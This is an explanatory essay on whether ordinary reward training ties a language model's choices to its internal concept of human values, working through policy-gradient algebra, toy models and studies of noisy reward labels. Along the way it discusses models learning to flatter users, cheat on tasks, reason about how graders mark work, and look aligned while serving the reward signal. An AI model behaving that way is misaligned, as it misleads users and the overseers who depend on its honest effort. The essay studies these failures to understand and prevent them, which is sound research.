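# Why training might never attach an AI's motivation to its concept of human values

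## Alignment by default and the link it depends on

Alignment by default is the outcome in which ordinary training, with no special alignment method, produces an AI model that pursues human values. Most research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the aims people have for them, starts from the worry that this will not happen. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) argues that it might, though he thought it plausible rather than likely. His argument has two steps. First, a model that learns to predict the world forms a simple internal representation of what people value. Second, later training on human feedback makes the model act on that representation, because using it is the easiest way to score well.

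Wentworth's argument concerns alignment with values, but people also use "alignment by default" for a weaker claim. According to Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?*, the phrase sometimes means only that models tend to do what users tell them to do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguished alignment with instructions from alignment with intentions, with the preferences people reveal in their choices, with the preferences they would ideally have, with their interests and with values. A model could follow instructions faithfully and still serve its user's interests badly.

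### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reward labels

Developers build a large language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, takes a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) and adjusts those numbers until the network predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, well across a huge body of text. The network is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions, and nobody labels the sentences as true or kind. Wentworth calls this kind of system an unsupervised learner.

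Fine-tuning then adjusts the same numbers further, usually with far less data, to change how the model behaves. In one part of fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In another part, called reward training, the model produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and the adjustments make well-graded answers more probable. A reward label is any such grade, whether a score, a preference for one answer over another, or a pass or fail on a piece of code. The label comes without an explanation, so a thumbs-up on an answer about a sick dog doesn't show whether the rater liked its accuracy, its kindness or its length.

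### Information about values, and a concept of them

What people do depends on what they value, so a good enough predictor of people must contain information about their values. Wentworth accepts this and then explains why it is not enough. A computer simulation of a forest that tracked every molecule would contain everything there is to know about trees, but no part of it would correspond to "tree". Someone who wanted to count the trees, or to set a machine to protect them, would first have to work out which molecules made up a tree, and the simulation would not help with that. Similarly, a molecule-by-molecule simulation of some humans could predict every word they would speak as their house burned down, but no part of it would correspond to "what these people care about". Wentworth calls the missing piece the embedding, meaning the specification of where in the model the thing sits. He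 thinks the hard part is pointing to values inside a model, since any sufficiently good model already contains them.

Some neural networks are more convenient than the simulation because trees have a simple embedding in them. A single neuron, a single channel, or a direction in the space of activations responds to trees. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes between input and output. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of them, which lets a researcher read off "how much tree" as one number. Simple embeddings of trees appear in several network designs, trained on different data.

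Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners form because it summarises the information relevant elsewhere in the world. The exact pattern of an oak's bark makes almost no difference to anything a hundred metres away, because the random motion of the air in between drowns out the signal. The presence of a large oak does make a difference. A simulation with unlimited memory can still track the bark, but a network with limited capacity does better to keep only the summary. Since the summary depends mostly on the world, different networks should arrive at similar ones.

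A reviewer in the comments under *Alignment By Default* broadly agreed but made two amendments. The first is that the concepts a system forms also depend on its built-in biases, such as favouring patterns that recur and stay together in space and time. The second is that some concepts are more natural than others. Anyone can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", but it never comes to mind when we try to make sense of what we see.

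Wentworth argues that human values can have a good summary even though evolution assembled them from whatever drives happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Trees are an evolved mess too, and "tree" is still a good summary of them. "Human" is presumably a natural abstraction in the same way, and he expected values to be one component of the information in it, roughly as branching pattern is one component of the information in "tree". If he is right, prediction alone gives a model a value concept, meaning an internal representation of what people value that is learned mainly from predicting data about people.

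### Which values the concept represents

In a later comment under *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth wrote that he is confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, but much less confident that the values themselves are, because they vary between cultures far more than the category "tree" does. The inputs are the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, as opposed to quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He added that nearly everyone he had talked to about the post had missed this distinction. Many readers took him to be claiming that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and the post does read that way in places.

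This weakens the first step but does not refute it. We can no longer assume that a predictor will find a complete representation of human values in the structure of the world, only that it will find the components of one. The argument then requires, roughly as Wentworth put it, that whatever values humans have add little complexity to a system that has already learned many natural abstractions. Whether they do is an empirical question, and cultural variation is some evidence that they don't.

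The reviewer raised a different difficulty, which is that "human values" can mean two things. It can mean the values an ideal philosopher would arrive at after very long reflection. The reviewer doubted that this is a natural abstraction, because he could look at ten examples of it and not recognise them. It can also mean human values as people ordinarily use the term. This sense requires no theory of natural abstractions, because a model that predicts human language has processed the phrase many times and formed concepts to match. But ordinary usage is full of contradictions, and the reviewer feared that an AI that maximised human values in this sense might produce a great deal of performative virtue and little improvement in the world.

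So the kind of value concept that a language model most clearly has is also the kind that would be least reassuring for it to act on. I think this limits how good the outcome could be even if the rest of the argument is right, though a model that acted on a muddled but recognisable idea of what people care about would still be much better than one that ignored it.

### Why reward training might use the concept

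Whatever data developers collect about what people want is at best a proxy for what people value, because raters can only approve what looks good to them. A system that learned from such labels alone would probably become good at earning labels. The second step in Wentworth's argument is that pretraining could help avoid this. Answers that serve people's values mostly get good grades, so a learner that already has a concept of those values can score well by using it. The system would then be using a model of human values "as a proxy for our proxy". This works only if the labels are good enough to indicate what people value, but not so good that the learner can work out how people produced them.

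The reviewer illustrates the shortcut with a person who does not speak your language, gets your attention and points at two power outlets in succession. You will conclude that they mean power outlets, not "places one should avoid touching with a screwdriver", although both outlets also fit that description. Two examples are enough because you already have the concept of a power outlet.

Another commenter under *Alignment By Default* restated the point in terms of learning theory. Suppose a learner sees many observations but only occasional labels. If the rule behind the labels has a long description, finding it from scratch takes many labels, but far fewer are needed if the rule has a short description given what the learner has already worked out about the observations. In an idealised case where each yes-or-no label rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten labels are enough to pick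 one concept out of about a thousand that the model already has (2^10 = 1,024). A rule that took a million bits to write down from scratch would need roughly a million labels.

By that calculation, a few labels could be enough to single out the value concept, but they might not be. The thousand candidates probably also include "what people say they value" and "what this rater will approve of", and a label rules out a candidate only when it doesn't match it.

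### The link

The discussion below is about the link between a model's concept of human values and its choices. It assumes that the model has this concept, meaning values as people ordinarily talk about them. The link exists if the model's choices causally depend on the concept across situations and still do after further training. A model can have an excellent concept of human values without this link.

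Suppose a best man pastes his speech into a chatbot on the morning of the wedding and asks what it thinks. The speech includes a long joke about the groom's former girlfriend. The chatbot replies that the speech is warm and funny and that he will do brilliantly. In a separate conversation, someone asks the same model what a good friend should do about a speech that is going to humiliate the bride. It answers that the friend should gently say so and suggest a cut. Ordinary training could produce both replies. Pretraining on a great deal of text about friendship and tact is enough to produce the good advice. But if raters tended to reward encouragement, reward training may have tied the reply to the best man to a habit of encouraging people rather than to the model's concept of human values.

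Researchers can look for splits of this kind. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes experiments in a small grid world that distinguish between how an agent represents information relevant to its task, reports it and acts on it. The experimenters alter the agent's written reasoning or internal activations and check whether its action changes. The information concerns the task rather than human values, but the same distinction applies to the wedding speech.

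### Three tests

The definition of the link yields three tests. The most direct is to change the activation of the value concept and see whether the model's choice changes. *BACH-V* (2026) describes a version of this test that uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to get a direction that detects a human-value concept. The experimenters then add a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model faces the same choice repeatedly, and record how the probabilities of the options shift. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same technique, known as steering, to broad categories of moral concern. It compares steering along one direction for a whole category with steering along a combination of narrower features.

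Steering shows that a direction can move a choice. It leaves open whether the model relies on that direction when nobody is pushing. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which concerns the language a model writes in and has nothing to do with values, uses a fuller set of checks. Besides adding to the direction, the experimenters remove it. With h for the activations, μ for their average and d for the direction (a vector of length one), the altered activations are

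h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

so that everything at right angles to d stays as it was and the component along d goes to its average. They also push in random directions with equal force, because a hard enough shove in any direction may disturb a model's output. For the link, removal is probably the most informative of these checks. If the chatbot praises the speech just as warmly with the value concept removed, the concept was not producing the praise. The inference is not airtight, since a network may hold the same information in more than one place. Researchers also have to find the concept before they can remove it, and Wentworth was not confident that they would recognise it, given that nobody has settled what kind of mathematical object a person's values are.

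A bad model could also pass this test, just as a swindler's choices depend closely on an accurate idea of what the victim cares about. The second test is therefore whether the model's choices keep following the concept in unfamiliar situations, especially those where what pleases people doesn't serve them. Wentworth himself expected the main failure to be a system optimised to look as if it is working the way people want. In familiar situations, such a system may behave identically to one whose motivation is linked to its concept of human values.

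Failures on this test need careful interpretation. The reviewer of Wentworth's post warned that concepts can break down in circumstances unlike those in which a model learned them. If a model does something terrible in a strange situation, it may have stopped acting on its concept of human values, or it may have acted on a concept that no longer tracked what people value. Both are dangerous, but only the first is a failure of the link.

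The third test is whether the dependence persists under further training. Developers often train a model in several rounds, and a later round can undo a dependence that an earlier one created. *The Value Axis* (2026) suggests how. It uses "value" to mean a model's internal estimate of whether it is on the right track, not human values. When the experimenters raised this signal in Qwen3-8B, a small language model, as it worked on competition mathematics problems, the model persisted with its current approach, and when they lowered it, the model backtracked. They also trained models to prefer a particular word from a list, such as "grapefruit", and the training raised the internal value that the models assigned to that word.

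A signal can therefore influence behaviour while further training changes what activates it. If the same happened to a value concept, the model's choices might still depend on the same internal direction, but that direction would respond to something other than what people value. A researcher who checked only whether the choices depended on the direction would miss the change. Testing for persistence means checking after each round of training that the choices still follow the concept and that the concept still represents the same thing.

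## How gradient descent could connect motivation to a concept

Reward training changes a model by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the model's numerical parameters, each in the direction that most improves the score. Whether this links the model's concept of human values to its choices depends on how each adjustment affects that link and how the effects add up over thousands of adjustments.

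### One update

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely used method. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a rater or a program gives each reply a reward. The training program then calculates each reply's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation (typical spread) of the group's rewards. Finally, it adjusts the model to make replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative advantage less probable.

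Suppose the model writes four replies to the best man. Three praise the speech and score 0, and one tactfully suggests cutting the joke and scores 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the tactful reply has an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If the raters had liked praise instead, the tactful reply would have had an advantage of about −1.7 and each of the others about +0.6.

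The adjustment itself, known as a policy gradient, is

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ A_g · ∇_θ log π_θ(y_g | x)

Here θ is all the model's adjustable numbers, Δθ is the change to them, and the step size η sets how large that change is. G is the number of replies in the group, Σ sums over them, and A_g is the advantage of reply g. π_θ(y_g | x) is the probability the model gives to reply y_g after prompt x. ∇_θ is a list with one entry for each adjustable number, showing how much a small increase in that number would raise the logarithm of that probability.

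Concepts appear nowhere in this formula. To see what it does to one, simplify the model. Suppose it scores each possible reply by adding up features, each multiplied by a weight, and makes the probability of a reply proportional to the exponential of its score. A feature is anything the network computes about a reply, such as how flattering it is or how well it serves the best man according to the value concept. Averaged over many samples, the change in the weight on a feature f is then

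η × corr(A, f) × sd(A) × sd(f)

where corr is the correlation between the advantage and the feature, and sd is the standard deviation across the sampled replies. In words, a feature gains weight if it tends to run high when the model happens to write a better-than-average reply. It doesn't need to have caused the reply. This is how a value concept that starts with no influence on the model's choices could acquire some.

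### Conditions for a link

Under two of the expression's four conditions, the concept must be active when the model chooses a reply and must rate some of the sampled replies above others (otherwise sd(f) is zero). If a model's concept of tact is active only when someone asks about tact, grades on its wedding speeches won't teach it to use the concept. Replies are restricted too. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a kind of answer that starts with a probability of zero stays there, because the model never produces one for the grader to reward. Developers work around this. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that rarely declined to answer questions it couldn't answer. The company first trained it to imitate examples, 66% of which were abstentions, and then used reward training to reinforce abstaining.

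The concept's output must also correlate positively with the advantage. If the correlation is negative, as it would be with raters who reward the model for praising bad speeches, the weight falls, and enough training could teach the model to prefer actions that score poorly under its own concept.

Gradient descent can strengthen the link between a model's motivation and its concept of human values only if the model still makes errors that the concept could help correct. If every sampled reply to a question gets the same grade, all the advantages are zero and the weights don't change. Reflection AI therefore discarded candidate questions on which all sixteen sampled answers earned the same reward. Similarly, if a rival predictor (any other feature that predicts the reward label) already earns the model full reward, no error is left to increase the concept's weight.

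The last condition is that the concept is at least as easy to read out as competing features. At equal correlation, a feature that varies twice as much gains weight twice as fast, and each unit of that weight changes the score twice as much.

Some evidence suggests that arithmetic of this kind describes real training. Reflection AI used the spread of grades at the start of reward training to predict how much each component of the reward would rise. Across 318 training runs, the predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. A simpler predictor, the best score the starting model could reach in several attempts, correlated at 0.46. The company fitted the one free constant on a single run. It also used how common each unwanted habit was at the start, and how well it scored, to predict whether the habit would grow or shrink. These results come from the developer's own runs. They concern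 behaviour visible to a grader and don't show that the weights on internal concepts move in the same way.

### Two features and clean labels

In an illustrative example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a model must classify a reply as good (+1) or bad (−1) using two features. The value concept c is +1 or −1. The rival feature s, which might be how encouraging the reply sounds, is +3 or −3 because the network represents it three times as strongly. The model computes a score, w_c·c + w_s·s, and classifies the reply as good with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both weights start at zero, and the labels always match the value concept.

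This is logistic regression, a standard method for learning to classify. Each example changes each weight in proportion to its feature's value times the label times the probability the model currently gives to the wrong answer.

Suppose first that the concept and the rival always agree. Every example then changes w_s three times as much as w_c, so the rival's weight stays at exactly three times the concept's however long training lasts. With weights of 1 and 3, the concept contributes 1 to the score and the rival contributes 9, which is 90% of the total. The model classifies every training example correctly. But if the concept counts for a new reply and the rival counts against it, the score is 1 − 9 = −8, and the model classifies the reply as the rival does. More training on the same data would make the model more confident in that classification.

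Next, suppose the rival predictor is right in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, the discordant cases, the rival and the value concept favor different actions. At the start, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.5 in every case, so the average pull on the concept is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The average pull on the rival is 0.5 × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2. Early training therefore strengthens the rival more than the concept, even though the concept is always right, and the model gets the discordant cases wrong.

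Later in training, the cases where both features agree have less effect on the weights, because the model soon becomes confident on them and little error remains. The cases where the features disagree still have plenty of error, and each one raises the concept's weight and lowers the rival's. The weights develop as follows when the steps are very small, with training measured as step size times number of steps.

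| Training | Concept's weight | Rival's weight | Score on a discordant case that the concept approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.48 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.58 | −1.1 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 0.48 | about 0 |
| 33,000 | 9.9 | 0.37 | 8.8 |

After about 10 units of training, or a hundred steps of size 0.1, the concept starts to decide the discordant cases. The rival's weight settles where the agreeing and discordant cases pull on it equally, which happens when e^(6·w_s) = 9, or w_s = ln(9)/6 ≈ 0.37. The rival's share of the score still approaches zero because the concept's weight keeps growing, but it takes about 33,000 units to drop below 10% on agreeing cases.

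Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved the general result behind this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When some weighting of the features classifies every example correctly, gradient descent on this kind of loss makes the weights grow without limit, while their proportions approach those of the maximum-margin separator, the weighting that leaves the most room, for its overall size, between the boundary and the nearest examples. In the example, that separator puts all the weight on the concept, because any weight on the rival brings the discordant cases nearer to the boundary. The gap between the current and final proportions shrinks only as 1/log(t), where t is the number of steps, while the loss shrinks as 1/t, so a training run can look finished long before the proportions have settled.

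The result therefore depends on both discordant cases and training time. Without any discordant cases, no amount of training helps. If the rival is right 99% of the time instead of 90%, the concept still eventually decides the discordant cases, but it starts to do so after about 150 units of training time instead of 10.

The same dependence on time can appear in deep networks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes an agent whose optimal policy was to seek the cheese in its environment, which is probably also what a designer would have wanted. If training had stopped at an early checkpoint, the agent would have had a different policy.

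Longer training is not always safer, though. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, considers a model that can do 80% of its tasks properly and can cheat on all of them, so honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. If the model rarely cheats at the start, it first learns to do the tasks properly, then learns to cheat if training continues long enough. Long training favours whatever earns the most reward. In the two-feature example, the concept earns the most because the labels are clean, but if the labels contained errors, the other feature could earn more.

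### What the example leaves out

Unlike the one-layer example, a language model has many layers of weights. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that linear networks of any depth approach the same maximum-margin separator, at least with the usual losses. But language models aren't linear, and the theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers deep networks only in a restricted setting where a single layer is trained. They also note that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, has a different bias. And if developers apply a penalty of fixed strength to large weights, the concept's weight can't grow forever, so the rival keeps a share of the score.

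The example also assumes that the features stay fixed. In a real network, the update that changes how much a choice depends on the value concept can change the concept too. This might help by making the concept stronger and easier to read out, but it might also shift the concept towards whatever earns reward, much as training on "grapefruit" raised the internal value that a model assigned to the word. We also can't assume that the effects of early training disappear, as those of the starting weights do in the theorem. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents through more than 100 training sequences and found that goals learnt early can persist.

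The example's most important omission is probably that in reward training, the model's own actions determine which data it sees. Logistic regression shows the model the right answer every time, whereas a policy gradient reinforces the right answer only when the model produces it. Each pull in the example is therefore multiplied by the probability of the right answer. Suppose again that the rival is right 90% of the time, and that the model chooses between two answers, earning 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Its chance of a right answer on discordant cases falls to about 2% before recovering, and the concept starts to decide those cases only after about 190 units of training, compared with 10 in the earlier example. The initial pulls are half as large, which explains a factor of two. The rest of the delay arises because a model that confidently follows the rival seldom tries the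 alternative. Methods that divide by the group's standard deviation, as in the steps above, boost rare successes and should shorten the delay.

Chance and starting conditions matter too. In *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, simulated runs that began with two equally rewarded actions at equal probability ended up favouring different ones, depending on which the model sampled first. With unequal starting probabilities and no sampling noise, the more common action pulled further ahead. The same mathematics applies if the two options are motives that lead to identical behaviour in training. The motive that was more common at the start comes to dominate, even if it leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. The post stresses that its toy models don't prove language models behave this way. But they do suggest a possibility that the two-feature example leaves out by starting both weights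 at zero, which is that pretraining may have given the concept or its rival a lead.

### Reward as a goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against the idea that reward training should make a model want reward, whatever concepts it started with. Reward enters the update formula only through the advantage, a number that scales the change to the model. Nothing in the formula puts a representation of reward into the network or makes the network pursue one.

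In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the agent does this, its network is probably processing the rubbish and the bin, so the updates build up habits of recognising rubbish and putting it away. If the agent later works out that the button changes its behaviour, it has no particular reason to press it, because no earlier update rewarded thinking about the button. Turner compares expecting the agent to care about reward with expecting an agent trained in a blue room to care about blue walls. He adds that selecting agents for high reward also selects for everything that reliably goes along with reward, including finishing the task.

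In a 2023 note, he limited the essay's scope to model-free policy gradients, methods like the one above in which the agent doesn't plan using a learned model of its environment. In November 2022, he withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because it isn't true in general. For example, the expression for feature weights shows that an update can strengthen a feature that played no part in the choice. He replaced the statement with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which fits the mathematics better.

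Critics dispute how much the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) describes the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Olli Järviniemi, reviewing Turner's essay, agreed that nobody should treat reward-seeking as true by definition, but thought various forms of it were very likely in practice.

*Physics of RL* (2026) gives a more specific reply by modelling a choice between reasoning about how the grader will mark the work and using task-specific skills. Training can favour reasoning about the grader if it earns more reward at the start, or if the AI gets better at it faster. Training on many different tasks favours it further, provided that it carries over between tasks at least as well as the task-specific skills do. The post says that researchers have already seen such reasoning emerge in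 training, but its own model rests on assumptions it calls unrealistic, such as that improving at one approach doesn't help with the other.

This reply is compatible with Turner's main point. Both fit the principle in Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (2025) that we should expect patterns of thought that lead to behaviour which causes training to select those patterns. Reward-seeking is one candidate among several, and it has to meet the same conditions as the value concept. It failed the first condition in Turner's agent, because thoughts about reward weren't active when the agent acted. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and graders before reward training begins, so thoughts about reward are available to it in a way they weren't to the agent with the bin. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what pretraining would change.

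Once active, a model's prediction of what the grader will reward is an unusually strong rival to its concept of human values, because a good prediction matches every label, including the mistaken ones. If the labels contain no mistakes, the value concept matches them all too, and the outcome depends on which of the two was easier to read out and which had a head start. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that this kind of analysis leaves out the effect of a model reflecting on its own motives, which could favour either one.

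## Random errors and disagreement in the reward labels

The people and programs that grade a model's replies make mistakes. A tired rater may approve a flattering reply, or mark down a tactful one after misreading it. Whether such mistakes prevent the model's motivation from attaching to its concept of human values seems to depend less on how many there are than on whether they follow a pattern. Random errors don't depend on any feature of the reply, while systematic errors do, so a model can learn to trigger them. Disagreement between raters can look like either kind of error, even when no rater has made a mistake.

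### How random errors weaken the signal

Two rates describe how often a grader is wrong. The false-positive rate, FP, is the share of bad replies that the grader approves. The false-negative rate, FN, is the share of good replies that it rejects. Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − FP − FN

A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that tosses a coin has a J of 0. If J is negative, the grader approves bad replies more often than good ones.

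Rad and colleagues worked out what these errors do to the advantage. Suppose the model writes a bad reply with probability p. Good replies earn a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN and bad ones with probability FP, so the average reward is

q = (1 − p)(1 − FN) + p · FP = (1 − FN) − J · p

The standard deviation of the reward is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantage of a good reply is (1 − FN − q)/σ = J · p/σ. The same calculation for a bad reply gives −J(1 − p)/σ. The difference between these averages is J/σ.

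For example, suppose half the replies to the best man are good, and raters reject 20% of the good ones and approve 30% of the bad ones. Then J is 0.5, σ is about 0.5, and the gap is about 1, compared with 2 under perfect grading.

The probability of a bad reply then changes over training as

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size. Only J can change the sign of the right-hand side. When J is positive, bad replies become rarer. When it is zero, the model drifts with the luck of the sampling. When it is negative, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", because errors slow the learning without changing where it ends up. At a J of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps.

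The same algebra applies when the value concept competes with a rival predictor. As Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, a reply's expected grade under random errors is FP plus J times its correct grade. The FP term is the same for every reply, so it disappears when the training program subtracts the group's average, leaving the correct grade multiplied by J. Random errors therefore favour neither the concept nor the rival, because they shrink the average pull on both by the same proportion.

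### A test on code

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. Automated tests checked each program the model wrote, and the experimenters flipped some verdicts at random to produce chosen error rates. The model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems before training. The table gives the results after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

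| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear, and a slightly negative J was enough to ruin the model. The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker. Accuracy was still lower at lower values of J when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would do.

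At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this fits their predicted rates of late learning, but those rates imply the opposite. The probability of a bad reply should eventually fall as 1/t² without false negatives and as 1/t with them, where t is training time. A better explanation is the start of training, when the model was failing about 87% of problems. If all problems were equally hard, the gap J/σ would then have been about 1.6 with only false negatives and 0.7 with only false positives.

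Many developers penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour, which Rad and colleagues did not do in this experiment. In their equations, training with this penalty settles at a point between the starting model and a perfect one, and a weaker signal moves that point closer to the starting model. Random errors then also lower the final performance, and more training doesn't recover it.

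### Strategies with a head start

Their equations also show that the effect of training depends heavily on what the model already does. Even perfect grading can't make a kind of reply more common if it starts with zero probability, and the factor p²(1 − p)² implies that very rare good replies become more common only slowly.

When several strategies all produce good replies, the commonest one eventually takes over. If y_i is a strategy's share of the good replies, then with a positive J it grows in proportion to

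y_i · (y_i − Σ y_j²)

Suppose three strategies start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The squares of these shares add up to 0.38, so the first strategy grows and the others shrink, although all three earn the same grades. Rad and colleagues derived this result and the one about zero probability from their equations but did not test either result.

The strategies in that model are patterns of reasoning, but the toy simulations of equally rewarded actions suggested that motives may compete in the same way. If a habit of suggesting cuts to any long text produced most of the good replies to the best man, and the value concept produced the rest, training would strengthen the habit and weaken the concept's influence. More accurate grading would only speed this up.

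### How much noise models tolerate

Some larger experiments seem to show that models can learn from very poor labels. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed the grades on a random 40% of questions, which makes J 0.2. The model's score on MATH-500, a standard set of test problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% with clean grades. When they reversed the grades on 50% of questions, which makes J zero, training failed.

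In another experiment, they stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using any of 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that" and "first I need to". The score still peaked at 70.21%, before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. The model had apparently learned most of what it needed in pretraining, and almost any reward that encouraged step-by-step reasoning would bring that out. So a high score under noisy labels doesn't show that the labels taught the model what was correct.

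Tolerance for wrong grades also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiments when 30% of grades were wrong, even though J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well a model already suits the task. Qwen2.5-7B tolerated bad rewards on maths and Llama-3.1-8B did not, yet both improved under random rewards on some tasks that suited them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a harsher test that replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when nearly all the labels were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers.

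These results could be good or bad for alignment by default. If pretraining already disposes a model to act on its concept of human values, rough labels might be enough to make it do so more often. But the outcome would then depend on the model's starting disposition, and labels of that quality may not correct a model that starts out inclined to flatter.

The effect of errors also depends on which grades they fall on. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained two models on programming problems while flipping 10% of the test results. Flips that applied to every reply in a group lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while flips applied to replies separately lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Lv and colleagues had expected separate flips to do little more than slow learning. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the size of the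 difference is uncertain.

Suppose again that the model writes four replies to the best man, of which only the tactful one deserves a reward. The tactful reply gets an advantage of +1.7 and the others get −0.6. Reversing all four grades reverses every advantage, so the update pushes the model in the opposite direction. If this happens to one group in ten, the other nine outweigh it, and the average update is 80% of what it would be with correct grades. If the rater instead wrongly approves one flattering reply along with the tactful one, both get +1.0, and the model learns to produce both.

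Separate flips can also cause updates when correct labels would cause none. When all eight replies in a group are good, neither correct grading nor a reversal of the whole group changes the model. But if the rater wrongly rejects one of the eight, that reply gets an advantage of about −2.6. These updates should cancel out over many groups, but they add noise and become more common as the model improves. This may explain part of the difference that Plesner and colleagues found, though they caution that this kind of algebra doesn't prove which errors do more harm. Human raters who judge replies one at a time probably make separate errors, the more harmful kind.

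Plesner and colleagues drew new random flips each time the model attempted a problem, so a model graded wrongly on one pass would probably be graded correctly on the next. A mistake in an answer key produces the same wrong grade every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, therefore argue that random flips poorly represent real training, where graders usually follow fixed rules. They replaced correct answers with the model's own wrong ones and found that accuracy fell by 1.5% when a tenth of the answers were wrong and by 9.8% when all of them were. An earlier experiment found a much smaller loss from supposedly all-wrong data, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right.

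They also looked at human mistakes. In a sample of 600 database questions with human-written answers, they found and corrected errors in 372. Models trained on the original answers were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. By the definition above, a mistake in an answer key is systematic, because replies that match the wrong answer get the reward. But the model can't exploit such mistakes in general without knowing which answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi consider them more harmful than random errors but less harmful than errors a model learns to trigger, which can make training collapse.

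Even purely random errors can do substantial harm. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the starting model, random label flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. Part of that loss may come from other details of the set-up. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so claims about how much noise language models tolerate are based largely on Qwen.

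### The two-feature example with wrong labels

The two-feature example shows why the pattern of errors can matter more than their number. As before, the value concept is +1 or −1, the rival is +3 or −3, and the two disagree in 10% of cases. With clean labels, the concept began to determine the outcome in those cases after about 10 units of training.

Now flip 10% of the labels at random. In every case, discordant or not, the label matches the concept with probability 0.9. The best fit is therefore a score of ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in favour of whatever the concept recommends. If w_c and w_s are the weights on the concept and the rival, this requires

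w_c + 3w_s = ln 9 when they agree

w_c − 3w_s = ln 9 when they disagree

The only solution has a concept weight of about 2.2 and a rival weight of zero. The model is less confident than it would be with clean labels, but it relies entirely on the concept. Starting from zero weights, the concept begins to decide the discordant cases after about 8 units of training, so in this example the errors don't delay this.

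Suppose instead that the raters make no random errors but grade according to the rival in 60% of the discordant cases, for instance by approving encouraging replies to bad speeches. Only 6% of all labels are wrong, but on discordant cases the label matches the concept only 40% of the time. The best score there is therefore ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4, and the model's judgment matches the rival's. More training on the same labels doesn't change this. The weights on both features keep growing, because greater confidence improves the fit on cases where the concept and the rival agree, but they grow in a proportion that keeps the discordant score near −0.4.

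With the random errors, a model that always followed the concept would match 90% of the labels, and one that always followed the rival would match 82%. With the patterned errors, they would match 94% and 96%. The patterned labels are more accurate, but they reward following the rival more than following the concept.

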